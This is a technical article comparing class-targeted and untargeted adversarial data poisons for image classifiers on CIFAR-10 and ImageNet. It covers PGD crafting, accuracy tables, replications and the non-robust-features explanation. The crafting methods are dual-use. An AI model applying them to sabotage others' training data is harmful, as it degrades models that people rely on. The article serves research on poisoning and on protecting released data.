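# Why class-targeted adversarial poisons outperform untargeted adversarial poisons

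## How adversarial examples are turned into training-set poisons

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered so slightly that people see no difference, but a trained classifier assigns it to the wrong class. Most research on adversarial examples concerns attacks on finished models, in which the attacker alters an image just before the model classifies it. These images can also do harm as training data. A neural network trained only on adversarial examples with their correct labels fits them almost perfectly but then misclassifies most ordinary images.

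Adversarial examples used as training data are an *availability poison*, a change to training data that lowers a model's accuracy on all clean test data, not just on one chosen input. They are also *clean-label*, because the poisoner alters the images slightly but keeps their correct labels. An untargeted attack pushes each image toward any wrong class, while a class-targeted attack pushes all images of a given class toward the same wrong class, which the attacker chooses in advance. Class-targeted poisons usually do more damage under the same small limit on how much each pixel may change.

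### The poisoner and the victim

*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) describes a poisoner and a victim. The poisoner can perturb the training images but does not know the victim's network architecture, initialisation or training routine. The victim trains a new network, the victim network, from scratch on the perturbed images and their labels. The lower this network's accuracy on clean images, the better the poison. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) describes the same setting as a game between an attacker and a defender. It also points out that the correct labels matter because standard data cleaning removes mislabelled examples, and an expert who checked every image here would find none.

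Someone might poison training data to spoil a rival's model. Tao and colleagues mention an accusation that the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab had poisoned competing products, which the company denied. Others want to protect data that they release. For example, a social media company might perturb its users' photographs before publication so that people who scrape them cannot train a useful model on them. In this protective setting, *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for keeping knowledge out of models, calls the party who perturbs the data the defender and the party who trains on them the adversary.

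Experiments on these poisons mostly use three standard labelled image datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* gives the split as 50,000 training images, 5,000 from each class, and 10,000 test images. According to TIB's *CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100* (2024), CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images spread over 100 classes, so each class has 500 on average. ImageNet has more than a million higher-resolution images in 1,000 classes. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.1% on ImageNet. Fowl and colleagues found that a poisoned network can score below chance, which would not happen if the network had simply learned nothing.

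The poisoner in this setting perturbs the entire training set. Early availability attacks on simpler models, such as support vector machines, often changed only a small part of the data, but a deep network learns from any images left clean. Fowl and colleagues trained a network on only a tenth of the clean CIFAR-10 images, and it reached 82.30% test accuracy. With poisoned images making up the other nine tenths, accuracy was slightly higher, at 85.34%. According to *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024), existing availability attacks usually need to perturb all of the training data to be effective.

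### The two-level problem

Ideally the poisoner would choose the perturbations so that the network trained on them does as badly as possible on clean data. Write $x_i$ for a training image, $y_i$ for its label and $\delta_i$ for the perturbation that the poisoner adds to it. $F(x;\theta)$ is the output of a network with parameters $\theta$, and $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the output departs from the label. Fowl and colleagues then state the problem as

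$$\max_{\delta\in S}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(F(x;\theta(\delta)),y)\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \theta(\delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_i L(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i).$$

Here $\theta(\delta)$ denotes the parameters the victim gets by minimising the loss on the perturbed images. The poisoner chooses $\delta$ from $S$, the set of allowed perturbations, so that those parameters give a high loss on clean images from $D$, the distribution from which the training set came. The two optimisations are nested because evaluating a set of perturbations requires training a network on the perturbed images.

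For simple models, the inner problem has an exact solution, which early poisoning attacks used. Deep networks have no such solution, so for each step of gradient descent on the perturbations, the poisoner would have to trace how a tiny change to each pixel affects every step of training and, in turn, the final network's errors.

Researchers therefore use approximations. An earlier method by Feng and colleagues keeps the two-level structure and trains an auxiliary network to generate the perturbations. Tao and colleagues timed it on CIFAR-10 at 7,412 minutes, or about five days. An attack on a fixed classifier took 38.5 minutes, including 25.9 minutes to train the classifier.

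### Attacking one frozen network

Fowl and colleagues dropped the inner problem altogether. They trained one network on clean data, froze its parameters $\theta^*$ and computed ordinary adversarial examples against it. This frozen classifier is the *crafting network*. The untargeted poison maximises its loss on the true labels:

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\ \sum_i L(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),\,y_i).$$

The class-targeted poison minimises its loss on wrong labels, which a *label mapping* $g$ supplies:

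$$\min_{\delta\in S}\ \sum_i L(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),\,g(y_i)).$$

The mapping is a permutation of the classes with no fixed point, so each class is assigned a different class as its target and no two classes share one. Fowl and colleagues abbreviate the poison as CT, and later papers often call it TAP, for Targeted Adversarial Poisoning. Tao and colleagues independently proposed the same kind of attack under the name P1. Zhang and colleagues classify it as an "error-maximizing" method even though its formula minimizes a loss, because lowering the loss on a wrong class raises the error on the right one.

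Each term in these sums involves a single image, so the poisoner can perturb the images separately and in any order, which suits a company whose data arrive over time. For the same reason, the untargeted objective does not link the wrong class of one dog image to the wrong class of the next. The class-targeted objective links them only through $g$.

Neither formula contains the victim network, so it is not obvious that perturbations computed against one classifier would also harm another with different parameters. The usual explanation relies on non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) uses this term for patterns that help classify natural images but that a very small perturbation can erase or reverse. A classifier trained only for accuracy uses such patterns as readily as ears or tails, and separately trained networks tend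 to learn similar ones. As evidence, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed the CIFAR-10 training images toward target classes under a fixed mapping, relabelled each image as its target, and trained a network on the results that reached 43.7% accuracy on the clean test set.

A clean-label poison contains the same kind of perturbation under the opposite label, so a dog image perturbed toward cat is still labeled "dog". Fowl and colleagues conjecture that the victim network then learns the added cat pattern, the *planted feature*, as a sign of dogs. This requires the perturbation to contain a pattern that another network can use, and not every adversarial perturbation does. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates examples built from non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. A new network would presumably learn little from adversarial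 bugs.

### Projected gradient descent and the budget

Both objectives require a search over tiny changes to the pixels. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack that uses only gradients of the loss. For each pixel, the gradient indicates whether a slightly higher or a slightly lower value would raise the loss. The attacker moves every pixel a small fixed amount in the direction that raises it, then brings back any pixel that has left the allowed range around its original value. This correction is the projection. The attacker computes a new gradient at the altered image and repeats the procedure. With step size $\alpha$ and $\Pi$ for the projection, one step is

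$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta^*,x^t,y)\big).$$

The class-targeted attack takes the same step with $g(y)$ in place of $y$ and a minus sign in place of the plus.

The *budget* $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, usually 4/255 or 8/255. Digital images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value move by at most eight levels. A change this small does little harm unless its direction is well chosen, and a longer search finds better directions. In Fowl and colleagues' comparison, random noise within 8/255 lowered a victim network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 94.56% to 90.52%. Untargeted poisons at the same budget left a ResNet-18 (a common image classifier with 18 layers) at 16.53% accuracy on clean test images when made with 50 steps of PGD, 9.87% with 100 steps, and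 6.25% with 250 steps, their standard setting. Ilyas and colleagues, and Tao and colleagues in part of their work, limit the overall length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel, so budgets in different papers are not always comparable.

PGD can start at a random point inside the allowed range, and the starting point affects where it ends. When Mądry and colleagues restarted it many times on the same images, the endpoints had nearly equal losses but lay far apart, with angles between them close to 90°. Many very different perturbations therefore raise the loss on the true label about equally.

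### One dog image under both attacks

In an example with invented numbers, the crafting network gives a clean photograph of a dog a probability of 90% for dog, 6% for cat and 2% for horse, and spreads the other 2% over the remaining classes. The target class is $g(\text{dog})=\text{cat}$. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the label, so the loss is about 0.11 for "dog" and 2.8 for "cat".

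On a photograph of a dog, the untargeted attack raises the crafting network's loss on the label "dog". If the probability of dog falls to 0.01%, that loss reaches 9.2, whether the network now predicts cat, horse or truck. Another dog photograph, or the same one from a different random start, may end up in another class. The class-targeted attack lowers the loss on a chosen label, such as "cat". When the probability of cat reaches 99.9%, this loss is 0.001 and the probability of dog is at most 0.1%. So a successful class-targeted attack also raises the loss on the true label, but only by making the network predict cat.

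In both cases the poisoner labels the altered photograph "dog". The class-targeted attack perturbs all 5,000 dog images in the CIFAR-10 training set toward cat, and because $g$ is a permutation, it perturbs no other class toward cat. The untargeted attack may perturb dog images toward several classes, and it may also perturb some deer and frog images toward cat.

In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Fowl and colleagues perturbed images of class $i$ toward class $i+3$, so dog to cat is only an illustration. For this rule to be a permutation, the last three classes must wrap round to the first three. In the class order given by UCF's *CIFAR-10 & CIFAR-100*, airplane goes to cat, automobile to deer, bird to dog, cat to frog, deer to horse, dog to ship, frog to truck, horse to airplane, ship to automobile and truck to bird. The rule ignores resemblance, so it pairs similar classes,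 such as deer and horse, as well as dissimilar ones, such as dog and ship.

With only two classes, the untargeted and class-targeted attacks are equivalent. If the classes are dog and cat, the only permutation without a fixed point swaps them, and their probabilities add up to one, so maximising $-\ln p(\text{dog})$ and minimising $-\ln(1-p(\text{dog}))$ both minimise $p(\text{dog})$. For a single image, PGD also takes the same steps in both attacks, because the update vectors differ only in length and PGD keeps only the signs of their entries. Tao and colleagues' tests on a two-class subset of ImageNet can therefore show that such a poison works, but not whether fixing the target improves it. With three or more classes, an untargeted attack can end in more than one wrong class. The label mapping reduces the possible targets to one, from nine on CIFAR-10, 99 on CIFAR-100 and 999 on ImageNet.

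## Measured accuracy under the two kinds of poison

Fowl and colleagues made both kinds of poison with the same procedure, so their results are the most direct measure of the effect of fixing a target class. On ImageNet, the class-targeted poison lowered accuracy far more than the untargeted one. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy clearly more at a budget of 4/255 and about as much at 8/255.

For CIFAR-10, both attacks used a ResNet-18 trained for 40 epochs (passes through the training set) as the crafting network. Both ran 250 steps of PGD, so neither had an advantage in computation. They also used differentiable data augmentation, computing gradients on randomly altered copies of the image, such as shifted ones. This makes the perturbation more likely to survive when the victim alters its training images in similar ways.

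The victims were five convolutional networks, each trained from random initial weights for 100 epochs using stochastic gradient descent, with three cuts to the learning rate. One was a ResNet-18, the same architecture as the crafting network. The others were VGG19, GoogLeNet, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2.

### CIFAR-10

The table shows the percentage of clean images that each victim classified correctly after training. Guessing would score 10%.

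| Training data | VGG19 | ResNet-18 | GoogLeNet | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.24 | 94.56 | 94.68 | 94.90 | 92.31 |
| Untargeted, 4/255 | 52.97 | 40.14 | 41.06 | 42.91 | 33.99 |
| Class-targeted, 4/255 | 28.49 | 23.79 | 23.05 | 20.90 | 20.53 |
| Untargeted, 8/255 | 10.98 | 6.25 | 7.03 | 7.16 | 6.11 |
| Class-targeted, 8/255 | 7.03 | 7.25 | 7.08 | 6.22 | 7.15 |

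At 4/255, all five architectures had lower accuracy when trained on the class-targeted poison than on the untargeted one. The difference ranged from 13.5 percentage points on MobileNetV2 to 24.5 on VGG19, and average accuracy was 23.4% with the class-targeted poison and 42.2% with the untargeted one. The largest margin of error that Fowl and colleagues report for any of the ten accuracies is 1.23 points, so chance differences between training runs cannot explain the gap.

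At 8/255 the results are mixed. The untargeted poison lowered accuracy by about one point more on ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, the class-targeted poison lowered it by about one point more on DenseNet-121 and four points more on VGG19, and they tied on GoogLeNet. Accuracy averaged 7.5% under the untargeted poison and 6.9% under the class-targeted one. Nine of the ten figures are below chance, and the tenth, for VGG19 under the untargeted poison, is just above it. The untargeted poison had already removed nearly all the accuracy it could, so a better poison could not lower accuracy much further.

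Incidental choices can also change accuracies this low by a point or two. Fowl and colleagues repeated the attack with SignAdam, an optimiser that keeps only the sign of each step computed by Adam. VGG19's accuracy fell from 10.98% to 8.92%, while MobileNetV2's rose from 6.11% to 7.15%. The change on MobileNetV2 is as large as the difference between the untargeted and class-targeted poisons on that network.

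It is also debatable whether 6% accuracy is a better result for the poisoner than 10%, the accuracy of random guessing. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) points out that some researchers, including Fowl and colleagues, want the victim's accuracy as low as possible, while others want it as close as possible to random guessing. Liu and colleagues prefer the second criterion because a network with very low accuracy may still have learned useful features, for instance if it consistently mistakes one class for another. On ResNet-18, the class-targeted poison's 7.25% is marginally better than the untargeted poison's 6.25% by the second criterion and marginally worse by the first.

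On CIFAR-10, the perturbation budget affects accuracy more than the choice of attack. Doubling the untargeted poison's budget from 4/255 to 8/255 lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 40.14% to 6.25%, whereas switching to the class-targeted poison at 4/255 lowered it only to 23.79%.

### ImageNet

On ImageNet the order is reversed. Fowl and colleagues used a ready-made ResNet-18 from the PyTorch library to craft the poisons, then trained a new ResNet-18 on each poisoned dataset, again for 100 epochs. Random guessing would score 0.1%.

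| Training data | Accuracy on clean images (%) |
|---|---|
| Clean | 66.56 |
| Untargeted, 4/255 | 45.07 |
| Class-targeted, 4/255 | 3.57 |
| Untargeted, 8/255 | 36.63 |
| Class-targeted, 8/255 | 1.45 |

A model trained on the untargeted poison at a budget of 8/255 kept more than half of its clean accuracy. The class-targeted poison left almost no accuracy at half that budget, so in this comparison a larger budget did not make up for leaving the target class unspecified. When both poisons used 8/255, accuracy was 25 times as high under the untargeted poison as under the class-targeted one.

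The class-targeted poison also works when training is short. In a 40-epoch run, meant for comparison with earlier work, the victim's accuracy was 1.57%, compared with 65.70% when trained on clean data. An earlier poisoning method based on aligning gradients reduced accuracy only to 37.58% in that setting, close to the untargeted poison's result after 100 epochs.

Most of the CIFAR-10 victims at 8/255 fell below chance, but none of the ImageNet victims did. The lowest ImageNet accuracy, 1.45%, is more than fourteen times the 0.1% expected from guessing.

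Fowl and colleagues attribute the gap to ImageNet's many classes, because untargeted attacks may reach only a few of them. Comparing ImageNet with CIFAR-10 cannot confirm this, because ImageNet also has larger images and far more of them, and the network used to craft its poisons had a different training history. CIFAR-100 would be a better test because it differs from CIFAR-10 mainly in its number of classes, but they did not run either attack on it.

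The class-targeted attack was also tested on face recognition, which involves even more classes. The poisoner perturbed only the photographs of 50 people, at a budget of 8/255, and the training set also contained clean photographs of 10,525 others. Accuracy on the 50 protected people fell from 86% to 8%. This shows that the class-targeted attack works with thousands of classes, but the experiment included no untargeted poison for comparison.

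### Untargeted poisons vary from run to run

In an appendix, Fowl and colleagues report that untargeted poisons are less reliable than class-targeted ones. Some of their untargeted poisons did much less damage than others, and they suspect that the random starting point of the perturbations strongly affects which wrong classes the attack reaches. The untargeted figures in their tables come from "one of our better performing poisoned datasets".

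This selection favours the untargeted attack. A typical untargeted poison would leave the victim with higher accuracy than the tables show, so the class-targeted poison's usual advantage is probably larger than 16 points on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 with a ResNet-18 victim, and larger than 41 points on ImageNet at the same budget. The tie on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 may also result from the selection, and a single untargeted poison at that budget could be clearly less effective than a single class-targeted one.

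The appendix gives neither the accuracies of the weaker poisons nor their number, so how much worse they are is unknown. The margins of error in the main tables don't measure variation between poisoned datasets either, because each untargeted row describes only one dataset. Those margins can only reflect differences between victims trained on that dataset.

The suggested cause is also open to question. If every image has its own random start, the effects of those starts should largely average out over the 5,000 images of a CIFAR-10 class, so two runs against the same crafting network should send similar shares of the class to each wrong class. Large differences between whole datasets would be easier to explain if the runs also used separately trained crafting networks. Accuracy does depend on the crafting network. When Fowl and colleagues replaced the ResNet-18 crafting network but kept a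 ResNet-18 as the victim, accuracy under the untargeted poison rose from 6.25% to 9.71% with a ResNet-50, 10.05% with a plain convolutional network, 12.42% with a MobileNetV2 and 18.53% with a VGG19. But these comparisons change the architecture, not just the training run.

Some poisoners can overcome this instability with extra computation. A social media company that holds the clean photographs can make several untargeted poisons, train a test network on each and release the most damaging one. Fowl and colleagues mention this possibility in defence of their selection. On a dataset as large as ImageNet, however, each test requires another full training run, and the best untargeted poison they found there was still far weaker than the class-targeted one.

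The class-targeted figures for both datasets come from a single label mapping, which shifts each label by three classes. Fowl and colleagues call the class-targeted attack more stable, but they do not report how its results vary between mappings or runs.

### The misattributed 6.25%

The best-known result from this work is the 6.25% accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Fowl and colleagues label this result simply "adversarial poisoning" when they compare it with earlier poisoning methods, the best of which left 19.85% accuracy. Their table of both attacks lists 6.25% for the untargeted poison and 7.25% for the class-targeted one.

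Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, mistakenly credit the 6.25% to the class-targeted attack. This is surprising, since four of them also co-wrote the 2021 paper. It is also hard to reconcile with one of their own footnotes, which states that the 2021 team had released only the untargeted version of its poison, so Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to make a class-targeted one themselves with the published code. They describe their poison, which left a ResNet-18 at 8.15% accuracy, as slightly less effective than the original.

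The correct figure is 7.25%, not 6.25%, so their poison fell short by 0.9 points rather than 1.9. The error matters more when someone cites the 6.25% as evidence for fixing the target. The untargeted poison had the better score on that dataset, at that budget and with that victim.

### Later runs of the class-targeted attack

Several groups have since run these attacks with their own training procedures. In 2022, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues varied the number of PGD steps in the class-targeted attack and found that it needs a long search, as the untargeted attack does. A ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned data had an accuracy of 61.84% when the attack used 10 steps, 11.59% with 100 steps and 8.15% with 250. The 8.15% was measured at the end of training, and the network was briefly much more accurate early on. They note that an earlier group had tried adversarial perturbations with only 20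 steps and had judged them weaker than perturbations that lower the training loss.

Liu and colleagues also used the original code for the class-targeted attack and obtained a much weaker result. Their victim's accuracy was 19.11% when it trained on images with random flips and crops, and 35.90% when it trained without them.

*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports 11.21% accuracy for an attack it calls AP and credits to Fowl and colleagues. It describes AP as "strong adversarial poisons" that inject non-robust features, which fits the untargeted and class-targeted attacks equally well. All figures below are for a ResNet-18 victim on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

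| Source | Poison | Victim's training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fowl and colleagues | Class-targeted | 100 epochs, three cuts to the learning rate | 7.25 |
| Sandoval-Segura and colleagues | Class-targeted | 100 epochs, learning rate cut at epoch 50 | 8.15 |
| Liu and colleagues | Class-targeted | 100 epochs, gradually falling learning rate, flips and crops | 19.11 |
| Liu and colleagues | Class-targeted | As above, without flips and crops | 35.90 |
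| Zhu and colleagues | Kind not specified | 200 epochs, gradually falling learning rate, flips and crops | 11.21 |

The class-targeted results range from 7.25% to 35.90%, a spread wider than the gap between the two attacks on CIFAR-10 at either budget. Judging which attack is stronger therefore requires results for both from the same laboratory, because comparing one attack's figure from one paper with the other's from another is almost no help.

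The cause of the spread is unclear. The victim's training may contribute, since the network in Liu and colleagues' experiments had a clean accuracy of 91.45%, about three points lower than in the original work. Stronger alterations of the training images are not a simple explanation. CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another and mixes their labels, lowered the victim's accuracy from 19.11% to 11.64% in the 2026 experiment. When Fowl and colleagues earlier tested CutMix as a defence against their class-targeted poison, it raised the victim's accuracy from 7.25% to 10.09%. CutMix therefore brought the two results closer together, with both near 10%.

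The poison's effect also depends on the type of victim network. Zhu and colleagues found that their AP poison worked about equally well on four deep convolutional networks, with accuracies between 11.21% and 11.80%. It was weaker against a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches and kept 24.21% accuracy. It barely affected a small fully connected network with three layers, which kept 61.03%, compared with 62.12% after training on clean images. All five victims in the original comparison were deep convolutional networks, so whether the advantage of fixing the target carries over to transformers or small networks is untested there.

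Zhu and colleagues also ran AP on CIFAR-100, where a ResNet-18 reached 3.73% accuracy, compared with 76.65% on clean data and 1% for guessing. Because AP's objective is unspecified, this result is harder to interpret than the one on CIFAR-10. If AP is untargeted, untargeted poisons are still highly effective with 100 classes, and the large gap seen on ImageNet must come from having even more classes or from some other property of that dataset. If AP is class-targeted, the result shows that class-targeted poisons work well with 100 classes, but not how untargeted ones would do.

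### Training without labels

Every result so far concerns supervised training, in which the victim network learns from labeled images. Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024) tested both poisons against contrastive learning in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, and the untargeted poison did more damage.

In contrastive learning, a network first trains without labels. It receives two randomly altered copies of each image and converts each copy into a list of numbers, called features. It learns to give the two copies similar features and different images different features. The trainer then freezes the network and uses labels to fit a linear classifier to its features. Someone who suspects that a dataset is poisoned might try this method after ordinary training has failed.

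Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, a contrastive method, using a poison budget of 8/255. Accuracy was 91.3% with clean data, 48.4% with the class-targeted poison and 41.5% with the untargeted one. Both poisons were much less harmful than under supervised training, but they still lowered accuracy far more than ten other attacks from the literature on supervised poisoning, which left it between 86.1% and 90.6%.

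A plausible reason for the reversal is that the first stage ignores labels. The class-targeted attack adds the same kind of pattern to all images with a given label, but a network trained without labels isn't trained to connect the two. Only the linear classifier in the second stage can learn that connection. Removing labels from the first stage doesn't weaken the untargeted attack, because its patterns have no consistent link to labels.

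Measurements of the features partly fit this account. Wang and colleagues calculated how evenly the features spread across the feature space for clean images and for poisoned images, and took the difference. Across the 16 attacks they tested, a larger difference went with lower accuracy (correlation −0.88). The difference was 0.77 for the untargeted poison and 0.44 for the class-targeted one. On a second measure, which compares the features of two copies of the same image, the two poisons were almost equal, at 0.17 and 0.18. The untargeted poison therefore disturbed the spread of the features more, but these results do not establish that the missing labels were the cause.

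The 6.9-point difference in accuracy is also less conclusive than it may look, because it rests on one published figure for each poison, and untargeted poisons vary from run to run. The difference also depends on how the poisons are crafted. Contrastive learning alters its training images more strongly than supervised learning does, with colour changes as well as large crops. When Wang and colleagues used these stronger alterations to craft the class-targeted poison, SimCLR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 39.1%, slightly below its accuracy under the ordinary untargeted poison. On CIFAR-100, the same change lowered accuracy from 25.6% to 20.1%, compared with 63.9% with clean data.

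## What networks trained on the poisons have learned

Accuracy measures how much damage a poison does, but not what the victim network has learned instead of the correct classes. Fowl and colleagues conjectured that the network learns to associate real features of the classes with the wrong labels. They tested this on CIFAR-10 by examining poisoned networks, relabelling the poisons and changing the network used to craft them. Several 2019 experiments on relabelled adversarial examples are also relevant.

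### One planted feature per class

Suppose again that the poisoner perturbs every dog photograph toward cat and keeps the label "dog". The added cat pattern appears only in images labelled "dog", so the victim network learns to associate the pattern with that label. A clean photograph of a cat naturally contains the same pattern, so the network classifies it as a dog.

The attack puts the pattern of class $g(y)$ on images labelled $y$. The victim should then assign a clean image of class $c$ to $g^{-1}(c)$, the class whose training images the poisoner perturbed toward $c$. Under the mapping from $i$ to $i+3$, that is class $c-3$, modulo 10. The victim should classify clean cats (class 3) as airplanes (class 0), because the poisoner perturbed the airplane images toward cat. It should also classify clean dogs as birds and clean frogs as cats.

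This would explain why poisoned networks can score below chance. The mapping never sends a class to itself, so a network that relied on the planted features to classify every clean image would get them all wrong.

This argument holds only if the planted feature outweighs the visible content. An altered dog photograph still shows a dog, and a network that relied on the visible animal would classify clean images correctly. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) reports that training-set perturbations more generally outweigh visible content. In one test, the experimenters added the perturbation made for one image to an image with a different label, and the poisoned ResNet-18 predicted the label of the image the perturbation was made for.

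Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, derived the planted-feature argument two years before Fowl and colleagues published theirs. He started from the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, in which images of class $y$ are perturbed toward class $y+1$ and labelled $y+1$. Training treats labels as arbitrary names, so subtracting one from every label should only rename the network's outputs. The subtraction also gives every perturbed image its correct label again, which makes the dataset a clean-label poison. A network trained on it should assign 43.7% of clean images to class $y-1$, labelling cats as birds and dogs as deer, for example. This is the same share that the network trained on the $y+1$ labels classified correctly.

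### Fitting the poison and failing on the originals

*Adversarial Examples Make Stronger Poisons* (Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021), an earlier workshop version of the main paper, reports that victim networks do learn their poisoned training sets. A ResNet-18 classified 99.99% of the poisoned training images correctly, and the other four victims all exceeded 99.9%. When the networks were tested on the clean originals of the same images, the ResNet-18 got 6.16% right, and the best of the five, VGG19, got 10.98%.

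These numbers rule out the possibility that the poison prevents training, which is how some other availability attacks are meant to work. They are also evidence against ordinary memorisation. A network that had memorised the photographs should do better on the originals than on photographs it had never seen, because the originals differ from the training images by at most 8/255 in any pixel value. The ResNet-18 did no better on the originals than on the test set, where it scored 6.25%. Removing the perturbation turned a correct answer into a wrong one for at least 93% of the training images, so the clean photographs are in effect adversarial examples for the poisoned network.

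The test does not show what the perturbations contain. If the poisoner had added an arbitrary pattern to each class, such as a fixed grid of dots, a network could also fit the training set and fail on images without the pattern. But an arbitrary pattern would not explain why the network classifies clean cats as airplanes in particular.

### Confusions on clean images

Fowl and colleagues perturbed all images of each class toward one other class to see which mistakes the victim networks make. They used this class-targeted attack only as a diagnostic tool in the workshop paper, but presented it as a poisoning method in the later version.

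Fowl and colleagues compared two heatmaps and report that their patterns match. One shows the attack matrix, which gives, for each true class, the share of its perturbed images that the crafting network assigns to each class. The other shows how the victim network classifies clean test images. By the planted-feature argument, the direction should be reversed within each pair of classes, since an attack that makes the crafting network classify dogs as cats should produce a victim that classifies cats as dogs.

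The match is good evidence because the victim network was never given the mapping. It was trained on correctly labelled images and tested on images without perturbations. It could learn the mapping only from the patterns added to the training images, and the mapping could affect its predictions on clean images only if those images contain similar patterns. Arbitrary noise could also be added to the training images, but clean images would not contain similar patterns.

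### Relabelling the poisons

If the perturbations contain useful features under the wrong labels, changing the labels should make the poison useful for training. Fowl and colleagues therefore relabeled each poisoned image with the crafting network's prediction. A dog image that the network mistook for a cat was now labeled "cat". They tried both one-hot labels, which name a single class, and soft labels, which give the network's probabilities for all ten classes.

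As a control, they used the same crafting network to label images from SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and trained new networks on these labeled images. The table shows percentage accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images.

| Training images and labels | VGG19 | ResNet-18 | GoogLeNet | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisons, correct labels | 10.98 | 6.25 | 7.03 | 7.16 | 6.11 |
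| Poisons, one-hot labels from the crafting network | 74.95 | 78.98 | 77.72 | 78.55 | 74.33 |
| Poisons, soft labels from the crafting network | 75.88 | 75.69 | 73.57 | 70.26 | 69.46 |
| SVHN images, one-hot labels from the crafting network | 31.13 | 30.19 | 40.71 | 40.31 | 34.18 |

The first three rows use the same pixels. Changing only the labels raised the ResNet-18's accuracy from 6.25% to 78.98%, about 16 points below its accuracy after clean training. To a person, the relabelled dataset looks mislabelled, while the poison looks correctly labelled.

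Some of the recovered accuracy may come from features that are at least partly robust. Nakkiran gives the example of a dog image perturbed toward airplane, which might become slightly bluer because airplanes usually appear against the sky. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested for such traces in the datasets of Ilyas and colleagues by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on clean images when the target classes were random, but only 6.81% when a fixed mapping set them. The relabelled poisons in the table fit neither case exactly, so such traces could account for part of their accuracy. This makes little difference to the poisoning argument, because a faint trace of blue sky on an image labelled "dog" is also a feature of the wrong class.

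### Features or a copy of the crafting network

The SVHN control addresses a rival explanation, distillation, which means training one network on another's outputs. The new labels come from a trained classifier, so they contain information about how that classifier divides up images. A second network might learn those divisions from the labels even if the perturbations contained nothing useful.

Wallace made this objection to the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019). He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, collected the 18,768 training images it misclassified, and labelled them with its wrong predictions, without perturbing any image. A new network trained only on these mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on the clean test set. He also labelled clothing pictures from Fashion-MNIST with the predictions of a network trained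 on handwritten digits. A new network trained on the clothing pictures then correctly classified 91.04% of real digits.

SVHN images labelled by the crafting network gave accuracies 37 to 49 points lower than the relabelled poisons did, which suggests that distillation is not the whole explanation. Still, their accuracies of 30% to 41% are well above chance, so the labels alone do convey some information. The control is also imperfect, because house numbers look very little like animals and vehicles and may draw on only a small part of what the crafting network has learned. Unperturbed CIFAR-10 images with wrong labels would make a closer comparison and would probably narrow the gap, given Wallace's 49.7%.

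Using soft labels instead of one-hot labels lowered accuracy on four of the five victims, by as much as eight points on DenseNet-121. Under the distillation account, soft labels should have raised accuracy, because they contain more information about the crafting network. This is weak evidence against that account, though, since after 250 steps of PGD the crafting network probably puts nearly all its probability on one class, which makes its soft labels almost one-hot.

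Nakkiran had already run a sharper test. He built perturbations that fool one particular network but contain nothing that other networks recognise. Alongside the network under attack, $f$, he trained ten more ResNet-18s, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, on the same data. For an image $x$ of class $y$ and a target class $t$, he minimised

$$L(f,x,t)+\mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i,x,y)\big].$$

The first term pushes $f$ toward the target, and the second keeps the other ten networks' predictions correct. He then repeated the relabelling experiment, perturbing images of class $y$ toward class $y+1$ and labelling them $y+1$. The budget was 8/255 and the search took 10 steps. The last two columns of the table show a newly trained network's accuracy on clean test images, first with their true labels and then with the labels shifted by one. All figures are percentages.

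| Perturbation | Fools $f$ | Same attack fools a new network | True labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's construction | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |

The labels in both datasets agree with $f$ on almost every image, so distillation should work equally well on both. Yet the network trained on Nakkiran's examples learned almost nothing about the true classes. It learned to match the labels to the visible content, so it called cats "deer". In their reply to Wallace, Ilyas and colleagues argue that Nakkiran's experiment disproves the idea that enough labels consistent with a model will recreate it. They add that Wallace's results fit their own account. A half-trained network may call a horse on grass a frog because it associates green backgrounds with frogs, and a new network trained on that mistake can learn the same genuine feature.

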